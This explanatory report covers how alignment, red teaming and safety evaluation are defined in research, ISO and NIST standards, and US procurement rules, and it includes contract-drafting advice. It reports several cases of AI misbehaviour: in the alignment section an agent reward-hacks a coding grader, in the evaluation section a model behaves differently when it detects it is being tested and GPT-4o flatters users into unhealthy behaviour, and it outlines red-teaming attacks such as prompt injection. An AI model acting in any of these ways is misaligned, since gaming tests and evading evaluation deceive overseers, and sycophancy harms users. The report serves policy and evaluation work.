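# What alignment, red teaming and safety evaluation mean in procurement contracts and technical standards

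## What the words mean in research, in engineering and in contracts

Alignment, red teaming and safety evaluation are terms from research on artificial intelligence (AI) that now also appear in procurement contracts and technical standards. A procurement contract sets the terms on which a government body or a company buys goods or services. A technical standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations, usually written by an expert committee, that buyers and regulators can adopt instead of writing their own. The contracts and standards that use these terms mostly cover large language models (LLMs) and the software that runs on them. LLMs are AI models that developers train on large amounts of text to answer prompts in natural language.

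Researchers use the three terms for open problems and for methods they are still working out, but in a contract the same terms create duties. A supplier that promises red teaming and does not deliver it may lose its payment, face a claim for damages or lose the contract. Whether it has delivered depends on what "red teaming" means. That is hard to settle because researchers disagree about it, and because safety engineers, soldiers and computer-security specialists had their own meanings for "safety" and "red team" long before anyone tested a chatbot.

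### Alignment in research

In research, alignment usually refers to whether an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Most current work therefore focuses on whether the system "behaves as intended" rather than on its goals.

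In a coding test, for example, researchers give an AI agent, a system that can plan and act with little supervision, a programming task and an automatic grader. They then check whether the finished program solves the problem or only satisfies the grader. In one case that Casper and Mindermann describe, the agent looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they can recognize it without a theory of the agent's values by checking whether the software does what the developer wanted.

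Other researchers would not recognise this as the main problem. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, surveyed 281 papers on the social desirability of AI behaviour. Annotators read each title and abstract and labelled the behaviour that the paper was trying to bring about. Their most frequent label was "underspecified", which they used when the abstract did not make the aim clear. A separate sorting of the abstracts by topic produced seven different ideas of what alignment is:

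| What alignment means in the papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that fits people's ratings and preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals and cultural norms | 66 |
| Less bias and fairer treatment of groups | 45 |
| Safety limits that hold even when users attack them | 32 |
| Fit to the individual user | 25 |
| Transfer of good behaviour across languages | 21 |
| Factual and consistent answers | 17 |

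The survey covers English-language papers from one computational linguistics archive, and an abstract can omit a definition that the paper gives later. Even so, the definitions vary enough to cause problems for a buyer. A supplier asked for "an aligned model" could offer one that fits the definition in any row, and an assistant that adapts to each user's outlook is a different product from one that treats all groups alike.

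Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. Safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a problem of control, in which the designer has given the system the wrong objective. Ethics researchers tend to treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests the objective serves. A purchasing officer who took advice from one expert in each camp could receive two test plans with little in common.

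### Safety as engineers use the word

Safety engineers define safety in terms of harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for committees that write safety provisions into standards, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. By this definition, a safe product still carries some risk, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable for a particular use.

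*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with alignment. In engineering, a requirement states what stakeholders want a system to do. Khlaaf reasons that alignment is a requirement, because it concerns whether the system meets somebody's intent. Safety concerns the harm that a system may do to people, property or the environment, and a system can do such harm while meeting all its requirements. Evidence that a model does what its developer wants is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

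Her example is a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane but forced other drivers to brake that sharply would meet the first requirement and breach the second.

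An alignment researcher can reply that no sensible developer intends collisions, so a properly stated intention already includes the safety requirement. Khlaaf answers that finding hazards nobody has thought of takes a separate risk assessment, not just good intentions. She seems right about the practice, though the research vocabulary accommodates her point better than she allows. Casper and Mindermann separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the needs of users and society. Her complaint is about verification without validation. Contracts are prone to this problem because buyers usually check a delivered product against its specification.

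Her second point is even more relevant to purchasing. Engineers assess safety within a defined set of operating conditions. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, so Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess the model's safety in general and proposes assessing one application at a time. This is hard for a developer that sells to everyone, but a buyer can usually do it because it knows what it is buying the model for.

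### Two kinds of safety evaluation

Broadly, a safety evaluation is any structured test of whether an AI system can or does cause harm. Researchers divide these tests into those that measure a system's abilities and those that measure its tendencies.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what harmful things a model could do if it tried or if somebody asked. In virology, for example, testers measure how well a model helps to develop laboratory protocols and compare it with human specialists. Casper and Mindermann report that leading LLMs have overtaken PhD-level experts at this. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted or under pressure, such as deceiving a user or, as in the coding test, gaming a grader. A model that knew a great deal of virology but refused every dangerous request would look dangerous in a capability evaluation and safe in a propensity evaluation.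 A contract that required only "a safety evaluation" would therefore let the supplier choose which result to produce.

The two kinds of test may examine different versions of a system. Refusals can hide an ability, so evaluators sometimes test a "helpful-only" version of the model, built without refusals. Customers normally receive the version with guardrails, meaning the refusals, filters and other limits on behaviour that the developer builds into the model or places around it. A capability result from the helpful-only version shows a buyer what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but a separate test is needed to show how well the guardrails work.

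Both kinds also have limits that a contract cannot remove. According to Casper and Mindermann, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Some models now detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. When the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

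### Fixed questions and adversarial search

A tester can measure capability or propensity with a benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks and produces a score. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the system's responses until one succeeds, so they can find failures that a list of questions written beforehand would miss. In a large competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already on the market.

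Each method has drawbacks for a buyer. Benchmark scores are easy to compare and to write into a contract, but developers learn to do well on the questions, and scores on lab tasks often fail to predict reliability in real work. Red teaming can uncover failures that nobody listed in advance, but it has no natural pass mark. The system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find, so a report with no findings may reflect either a sound model or inadequate testing. Casper and Mindermann cite GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed a degree of flattery that led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

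### Red teams before AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a board game that the Prussian army adopted for war gaming in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency formed red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to probe their own defences in a similar way.

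In these settings, red teams tested plans and organisations as much as machines. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, group the older methods into three families: arguing the best case against the prevailing view, acting out an attack or a failure, and probing a system for weak points. They distinguish penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a target, from red teaming, which also examines the people and procedures around the target. One security practitioner told them that his job was to tell the client it needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models.

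AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" but mostly kept only the probing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described one such exercise, a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. Thousands of people signed up to test eight LLMs, mainly by typing prompts. They tried to make the models insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Khlaaf would call this stress testing, because a security red team measures whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, which prompting a model does not measure. Singh and colleagues heard the same objection from a practitioner, who said that security people respond to tests for fairness or transparency with "that's not really red-teaming".

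The two groups would do different work under the same heading, although the argument can sound like professional jealousy and prompting does find real faults. A security firm might send a fake email to the supplier's staff and time how long they took to raise the alarm. An AI tester might spend the day coaxing the chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Both could bill their work as red teaming, so a buyer who wanted one service could receive and pay for the other.

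### How a document gives a word force

When a city buys a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, the supplier's obligations under the terms "alignment", "red teaming" and "safety evaluation" will depend on the contract's legal mechanisms, most of which are much older than AI.

If a contract's definitions clause defines red teaming, that definition governs, even if it differs greatly from research usage. A 2023 US executive order contained one official definition that drafters could copy. If the contract has no definition, a court will generally consider the ordinary meaning of the word, the rest of the contract and the custom of the trade. Custom is little help here, because Majumdar and colleagues find no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. If doubt remains, many courts resolve it against the party that drafted the clause, which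 in public purchasing is often the buyer.

The city can also take its wording from a standard. A clause requiring the supplier to comply with a named standard incorporates that standard by reference, so its requirements become contract duties without being reprinted. The reference should give the edition, or the parties may later disagree about whether a revision applies. Only part of the standard will bind the supplier. Normative text contains what a supplier must meet to claim conformity, and it marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Informative text, such as notes, examples and many annexes, only explains. Under ISO's drafting rules a definition may not contain a requirement, so a standard can define an AI test in detail without requiring anyone to carry it out. Conformity assessment, in which the supplier or an outside body checks that a product or organisation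 meets the standard, also covers only the requirements.

The next question is how strong the supplier's promise is. The supplier might guarantee that the chatbot will not give false advice, in which case one wrong answer to one resident is a breach. If it promises only reasonable efforts to prevent false advice, the city has to show that the supplier did less than it reasonably should have, and the test records become the main evidence. Suppliers have good reason to refuse the guarantee. Casper and Mindermann state that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

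A contract of this kind usually consists of several documents, which may conflict. The city's specification might require adversarial testing while the supplier's usage policy, its list of permitted and forbidden uses, prohibits attempts to get around the guardrails. An order-of-precedence clause ranks the documents, which determines whether the city's testers may begin. Drafters need to check the ranking because the clause that has long been standard in negotiated US federal contracts puts specifications last.

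The firm that sells the chatbot may license the model from a developer. The city then has a promise from a seller that may be unable to inspect the model, and no contract with the developer, which can. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring the seller to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. It works only if the developer agrees, and a small reseller may lack the bargaining power to insist.

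A contract needs separate provisions to give a red-team report consequences. An acceptance test is a check the product must pass before the buyer has to take delivery and pay, such as answering 98% of 500 questions about housing benefit correctly. A termination clause lets the buyer end the contract, often after giving the supplier notice and time to fix the problem. If the contract links neither of these to the red-team report, the supplier may have done everything it promised even if the city receives a disastrous report.

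### Six questions for a short clause

To find out what a testing clause requires, a reader can put six questions to it:

1. What is tested?
2. For which failure?
3. By whom?
4. With how much effort?
5. What counts as passing?
6. What follows from failing?

The city's contract could include the clause "The supplier shall red-team the model." This partly answers the first question because it names the model, but residents will use a chatbot with a search function and perhaps a connection to their records. The clause answers none of the other questions. The table shows two ways a supplier might carry it out.

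| Question | Two-hour prompt session | Three-month expert campaign |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | The general model, through an ordinary chat window | The model with and without its refusals, then the city's chatbot with its data connections |
| For which failure? | Insults and hate speech | False benefit advice, disclosure of residents' records, and hijacking through instructions hidden in documents |
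| By whom? | Two of the supplier's employees | Outside security testers, benefits advisers and speakers of the city's main languages |
| With how much effort? | Four working hours in total | Eight people for three months, with automated attacks running alongside |
| What counts as passing? | The clause sets no pass mark | The clause sets no pass mark |
| What follows from failing? | The clause requires nothing | The clause requires nothing; any repairs are the supplier's choice |

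Both suppliers can say that they have red-teamed the model. Singh and colleagues found that most red teaming of generative AI follows four steps: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the model, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce misbehaviour and test future models. Two employees with a chat window and a page of notes can complete all four steps in a morning. CSET warned regulators in 2023 that a testing requirement without a common definition of red teaming would be "wide open for interpretation", and the warning applies equally to buyers.

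The city could argue that the supplier failed to use reasonable care and skill. In many legal systems, suppliers of services are expected to do so even if the contract doesn't mention it, and a judge might well consider four hours too little for a system that advises people about their rent. But to win, the city would need evidence of what a competent red team normally does, and the supplier could call experts to testify that there is no norm. The clause also causes a problem earlier, during bidding. A supplier that has priced the two-hour session can undercut one that has priced the campaign, and the clause doesn't entitle the city to treat the cheaper offer as inferior.

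The obvious remedy is a detailed specification, and there is demand for one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society which projects would bring the most security for the effort. Specifications for top-tier AI security red teaming ranked second. Some of the authors work for a company that sells red teaming, and they disclose that adoption of the proposal could enlarge its market. A recognised specification would still give a court the norm it now lacks.

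A contract can also specify too much. Military red teams are useful because they stand outside standard procedure, and Singh and colleagues argue that standardising them would weaken their ability to expose mistaken decisions. A contract that listed every attack would turn red teaming into a benchmark that the supplier could prepare for. The city can instead specify the system to be tested, the harms that matter to its residents, the testers' independence and access, and a minimum number of hours, and leave the attacks to the testers. The pass mark needs the most thought. If the supplier hires the testers and passes only when they find nothing, it has an incentive to hire bad ones. That incentive is weaker if the supplier must report every successful attack, repair the fault and let the same testers try again, particularly when the city withholds payment until they have finished.

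## The 2023 executive order's definition of red teaming

The term "red teaming" entered US federal policy in July 2023, when seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. One was to have their own staff and outside testers red-team new models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. The companies did not define the term or set a minimum effort or pass mark, and no customer could have enforced the commitment. The White House also backed a public test of chatbots at DEF CON that August.

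On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies, so its definitions mostly affect suppliers through the rules and contracts those agencies write. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. Biden directed the Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to prepare testing guidelines for developers. He also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government.

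The order called those models "dual-use foundation models". They had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (Covington, 2023) noted that it was still unclear how the government would decide which models qualified. Even so, a researcher could design a test for each of these dangerous capabilities. The order's definition of red teaming, which purchasing officials later adopted, is much less specific.

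### The definition, phrase by phrase

The order cites no source for its definition of red teaming, so readers can only infer the origin of each phrase from how security and machine-learning specialists use it.

The first sentence of the order's definition describes red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". "Vulnerability" is a security term for a weakness an attacker can exploit. "Flaw" is broader, and includes a chatbot misstating benefit rules when nobody is attacking it. "Structured" excludes casual experimentation, though a tester with a one-page plan could probably meet the requirement. The order separately defines "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that runs "in whole or in part using AI", so a test of a city's chatbot would cover the search function and database as well as the model.

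Under the definition, this work is done "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The idea of a controlled environment probably comes from security, where testers attack an isolated copy to avoid damaging the live system. Collaboration fits AI better, because a security red team may work without the defenders' knowledge, while AI testers need the developer's cooperation to see anything beyond the public product. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, hand-picked experts sometimes received versions of a model without its guardrails, which only the developer could supply.

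In the second sentence, dedicated red teams "adopt adversarial methods". Both fields use "adversarial". To a security tester it means behaving like an attacker, and to a machine-learning researcher it also means building inputs that make a model fail. The failures on the list come mostly from machine learning:

- "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which reflects research on toxic text and on fairness between groups;
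- "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", a phrase wide enough for the deception and reward hacking that alignment researchers study;
- "limitations", a standard heading in the documents that developers publish with a model;
- risks from "misuse of the system", the item closest to security because it assumes a user with bad intentions.

The definition requires only a structured effort to find flaws. Its other parts are qualified, since the environment is "often" controlled, red teams do the work "most often", and the failures listed after "such as" are examples. A supplier that ran a fixed list of questions could therefore argue that it had red-teamed its product, even though researchers use the term for a search that adapts to what the system does.

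### The dispute over its breadth

In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that most traditional definitions of red teaming centre on imitating attacks against an organisation's security. The order's definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require an attack. The Center suggested that definitions, and the legal protections for testers, might have to change as AI red teaming spread, so it did not treat the difference purely as a mistake.

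Others in the industry welcomed the order. A contributor to The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order* commended the administration for endorsing red teaming, which the contributor said DEF CON had shown to be valuable. The contributor also called testing under realistic pressure the fastest way to make models more secure and said ethical hackers were ready to help. People who sell that help have an interest in the policy, though this doesn't make the claim wrong.

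Majumdar and colleagues defend a broad definition of red teaming. They argue that cybersecurity, and then AI red teams, adopted an older practice and reduced it to attack. They want red teams to bring together people from several disciplines and examine the developer's processes, incentives and organisation as well as the product, and they consider collecting "gotcha" failures a poor substitute. Their argument answers the complaint that the order strayed from security usage, but red teaming this broad is hard to procure. A buyer can ask for a list of successful attacks, but reviewing a supplier's incentives requires access that few suppliers will grant.

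Practitioners also differ on what red teaming involves. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who red-team generative AI. Two who worked for outsourcing firms described simulating hackers to find security faults. Employees of technology companies described more interpretive work, judging a system's responses and the human factors around it. The order's definition covers both kinds of work.

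Feffer and colleagues made the more basic objection that the definition was "strikingly vague", because it left open which risks red teaming can catch, who should take part, what resources they need and how they should report what they find. They asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes", and warned that offering it as a solution to every risk came close to security theatre, meaning measures that appear to protect people but don't.

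Their evidence came from the DEF CON event and five exercises by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The testers were experts, crowds or other language models. Crowds had limited time and could reach the model only through the developer's interface. Some kept returning to one kind of failure because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds of attack could go untested. Only half of the six exercises led to published examples of bad behaviour, including one for which Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. The sample is small and relies on what companies chose to disclose, so it may understate what they do in private. It still supports the complaint that red teaming had narrowed in practice to prompting a model.

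If the definition is too broad, red teaming can be too narrow in practice, because the supplier is free to choose the cheapest test.

### What a contracting officer had to ask for in 2024

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, brought the term into federal purchasing through two memos. Like the order, the memos give instructions to agencies. A supplier has to meet a requirement from them only if the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, includes it in the contract.

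The first memo, M-24-10, is OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its strict rules applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. They required the agency to test each system in conditions as close as possible to real use, have an office that had not helped develop it review the evidence, and repeat the test at least once a year. If the results did not show that the system would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control, the agency was not supposed to use it.

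In a separate part of M-24-10 that contains recommendations, OMB encouraged agencies to require test results from suppliers of generative AI, including results of red teaming against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". OMB's examples were already narrower than the order's definition, because they are all outputs that a tester can look for from a chat window.

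OMB turned the recommendation into a requirement six months later with M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). The requirement covered "general use enterprise-wide generative AI", meaning a broadly capable system that an agency buys for many tasks and for more than one of its parts. This would include an assistant that helps a whole department write and summarise, but not a chatbot that only answers questions about housing benefit. OMB strongly encouraged agencies to use the same terms in other generative AI contracts.

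For a system that qualified, the contracting officer had to include terms obliging the vendor to document:

- its testing before and after release;
- its red-teaming results, including relevant results from third parties;
- what it had done about the problems that testers found.

The documents had to let the agency follow the reasoning behind the conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results. This was demanding at a time when Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for reporting such work. An agency could count test reports from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, towards the requirement.

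M-24-18 defined "red-teaming" only by reference to section 3(d) of the executive order, so it inherited that section's vague definition. OMB partly compensated by suggesting nine optional categories of risk for the documents to cover, taken from NIST's guidance on generative AI. They ranged from information about weapons of mass destruction to false content, privacy and bias. One had the opaque name "Human-AI Configuration". Its footnote raises the central concern of alignment research by mentioning "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

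In the paragraph's heading, OMB told vendors to conduct red teaming, but the terms beneath it only required them to document results. OMB set no minimum effort, so documenting the results of the two-hour prompt session from the earlier example would have been enough. A vendor that disclosed a serious fault and a weak fix would also have met the documentation requirement.

### Revocation and replacement

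President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to make M-24-10 consistent with a policy of American dominance in AI, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

The red-teaming requirement was short-lived. OMB applied M-24-18 from 1 December 2024 to new contracts for AI that affected rights or safety, and to everything else from 23 March 2025, starting with solicitations, or invitations to bid, issued from that date. The order that contained the definition had been revoked two months before the March date. OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April, eleven days after the wider requirement began. Any contract that already contained the clause would have kept it unless the parties agreed to a change.

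Two OMB memos replaced the old pair. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs how they buy it and applies to solicitations from 30 September 2025. As a result, neither memo's contract terms covered new solicitations for nearly six months.

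| Testing duty | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test in conditions as close as possible to real use | Develop tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| If the vendor withholds its code, model or data | Query the service, or send the vendor test data | The same |
| During use | Test at least yearly and after significant changes | Test and review periodically, "where feasible" |
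| Differences between demographic groups | Measure them for rights-impacting AI | No separate test; the impact assessment deals with unlawful discrimination |
| Before award | Compare products when buying general-use generative AI | Test proposals for AI generally, "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Agency's own test data | Use it for AI that affects rights or safety | Use it for independent evaluations under AI contracts generally |
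| Disclosure of test results | The contract may not forbid it | The contract may not forbid it inside government |
| Red-team results | Require them for general-use generative AI | No duty |

Most of the testing requirements remained. Brookings, in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, emphasised that agencies must still test before deployment, assess impacts, monitor performance and provide for human intervention. OMB also extended some purchasing duties. Agencies must now try to test what bidders offer before choosing a winner, and the rule that they evaluate systems with their own data now applies whether or not a system affects rights or safety. They should also keep that data from the vendor, which makes it harder to train a model specifically to pass the test.

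Other, less obvious changes also weaken the duties. The new wording drops the requirement to retest at least once a year. The old terms let an agency publish how it tested a product and what it found, but the new ones protect only internal disclosure. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists judged that leaving more to each agency makes consistent implementation harder. That seems likely, since an agency with few technical staff can interpret "where feasible" very differently from one with a testing laboratory.

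The terms "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" and "algorithmic discrimination" disappeared. "Red-teaming" remains only in a footnote to M-25-22, which OMB carried over from the 2024 text. The footnote gives developing general methods for "evaluating or red-teaming AI capabilities" as an example of work that the memo does not govern. M-25-21 does not use the term. It lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" among the sources of risk but prescribes no adversarial test for it.

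### High-impact AI and testing before deployment

M-25-21 replaces the two old categories with one, "high-impact AI". A system is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. This applies even if an official checks the output. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding claims for federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption, but must do so in writing.

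The same language model can be in or out of the category depending on how it is used. The presumption would apply if a federal housing office used the model to decide applications. If staff used it to polish letters, M-25-21 would not require the office to test it before deployment, even if it could insult or mislead many people.

For a high-impact use, the agency must prepare tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce the risks. The housing office could meet the testing requirement by running several hundred old applications through the system and comparing the results with the correct decisions, even if nobody tried to deceive the system with a forged document. A reviewer who did not work on the system then comments on the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

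Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A small, temporary pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

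### The six questions applied

The table compares the 2024 clause that used the words "red-teaming" with the testing duties that replaced it.

| Question | Red-teaming clause in M-24-18 | Testing under M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | General-use generative AI | AI that an agency buys, with extra tests for high-impact uses |
| For which failure? | Risks that the vendor and the agency choose, with nine suggestions | Poor performance, unfitness for purpose and harm to rights or safety |
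| By whom? | The vendor or third parties | The agency, or the vendor under close supervision |
| With how much effort? | No minimum | No minimum, but the vendor must allow the time that an independent evaluation needs |
| What counts as passing? | No pass mark | The agency decides; for high-impact uses an official accepts the risk |
| What follows from failing? | The vendor documents its repairs | The agency must stop a high-impact use whose risks it cannot properly reduce; OMB encourages terms that make vendors fix faults |

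On most rows, the 2025 duties are more useful to a buyer. The agency sees the product perform on its own data instead of relying on the vendor's account, and a bad result can end the product's use. But the agency no longer has any assurance that somebody has attacked the system. A hidden set of ordinary housing applications will expose a model that misreads income, but it will probably miss one that follows an instruction buried in an applicant's bank statement. Nothing in M-25-21 or M-25-22 stops a contracting officer from also requiring red teaming, but the officer would have to define it, and copying the 2023 definition would leave the vendor free to choose the two-hour session. OMB returned to language models in a later memo on unbiased AI, M-26-04.

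## NIST's definitions of safety and evaluation

OMB took its list of generative AI risks from NIST, the Department of Commerce agency that maintains the country's measurement standards and publishes guidance on computer security and AI. NIST does not regulate AI developers and cannot penalise one whose model fails a test. Its main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, came out in January 2023, after Congress asked for such a framework in a 2020 law. NIST describes it as "voluntary" and suited to organisations of any size in any sector.

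### How a contract makes the guidance binding

Computer security provides a precedent. NIST's SP 800-171 sets security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and Defense Department contracts oblige suppliers to meet them. In 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a compliance score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142. MORSECORP left the old figure in the government's records for almost a year, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims over this and other security failings.

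The government can enforce that duty because SP 800-171 consists of separate requirements that an assessor can mark as met or unmet. NIST also writes instructions for the assessor. Ross and Pillitteri (2025) drafted such instructions for a stricter set of requirements in *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes outcomes for an organisation to work towards, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Users choose the outcomes that suit them, and NIST awards no score or certificate. Suppose a city's chatbot contract required the supplier to "follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". A supplier with a risk policy, a list of hazards and some test notes could claim to have done so. One with no records would probably be in breach, so the clause has some force, but the clause would be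 stronger if it named particular outcomes and the evidence the city wants for each.

### "Safe" under defined conditions

NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary for trustworthiness. A safe AI system is one that does not, "under defined conditions", create a situation where "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered".

NIST's definition of safety lists only a few harms. Wrong advice about housing benefit could cost a resident their home, so the city could argue that it counts as one of them. It would be harder to argue this for an insult, a leaked record or worse service for one ethnic group. NIST treats privacy and fairness as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. A supplier that promised a safety evaluation "as NIST defines safety" could therefore leave out discrimination, which the 2023 executive order had listed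 first among the failures that red teams look for.

"Defined conditions" is even less specific, because NIST does not define them. Khlaaf also ties safety to operating conditions, but someone has to write them down. If the city does not, the supplier may define them as use that complies with its usage policy. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice only to people who broke that policy would then count as safe. NIST covers attackers under a separate heading, "secure and resilient", so the city would need to cite both headings.

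Unlike ISO/IEC Guide 51, NIST's definition of safety makes no allowance for acceptable risk. NIST addresses acceptable risk separately in Measure 2.6, an outcome under which the organisation shows that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. NIST does not prescribe the tolerance, so the supplier can set its own if the contract merely cites the framework.

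The definition does not depend on what the developer intended or what goals the model has. When NIST writes about aligning something in the framework, it means people's decisions about an AI system, which responsible practices can help align "with intended aim and values". A company could achieve this with good management and still sell a model that exploits flaws in how it is graded.

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

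NIST's general term for checking an AI system is TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces observations, and evaluation judges them. Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks it against its intended use.

NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management. To validate a system, a supplier must provide evidence that the system meets the requirements for a "specific intended use". This is narrower than Casper and Mindermann's definition, because a supplier could validate a chatbot against requirements that left out an important harm. The phrase "specific intended use" still helps a buyer, because a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that the chatbot can advise this city's tenants.

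For the city, verification might mean checking 500 answers against the benefit rules. Validation might mean watching residents use the chatbot and counting how many then file a correct claim. The two-hour prompt session would provide neither, though the supplier could fairly call it testing. NIST wants this work to continue throughout a system's life and says that those who verify and validate should ideally be different people from those who test and evaluate. This is only a recommendation, so a buyer that wants independent testers has to ask for them in the contract.

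### Red teaming in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's most direct treatment of red teaming is in AI 600-1, which it published in July 2024 as a supplement to the framework. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the document, titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, in response to the 2023 order. It sets out twelve risks of generative AI and more than 200 suggested actions. NIST took advice during the work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the university held a workshop that February with speakers from companies, government and universities.

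The profile calls red teaming an evolving practice and repeats the order's phrases about a controlled environment and collaboration with developers. It describes the purpose as finding out how a model might behave badly and stress-testing its safeguards. NIST classes red teaming as "structured public feedback", alongside field trials and consultation with affected communities, which may surprise readers from computer security.

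The profile gives much more detail than the order about who should do the testing. A red team may consist of ordinary users, specialists, both, or people working with AI tools. NIST recommends that team members have varied backgrounds and know the field in which customers will use the system. It also names attacks to try, including prompt injection, which inserts hostile instructions into a model's input, and attempts to extract personal information from the training data.

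Feffer and colleagues asked what the criterion for success was in each red-teaming exercise they studied. The profile does not include such a criterion or set a minimum level of effort. A city that copied the profile's suggested actions into a contract would have good answers about which failures to test for and who should test for them, but it would still have to decide what counts as passing.

The profile also nearly adopted the research sense of alignment. In the April 2024 draft, the risk called "Human-AI Configuration" included the misalignment of goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final definition instead covers mistakes that people make about AI, such as relying on it too heavily or becoming emotionally attached to it. OMB's purchasing memo of October 2024 kept the draft's wording in a footnote, so for a few months the guidance for federal buyers included misaligned goals,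 which NIST had dropped from its definition.

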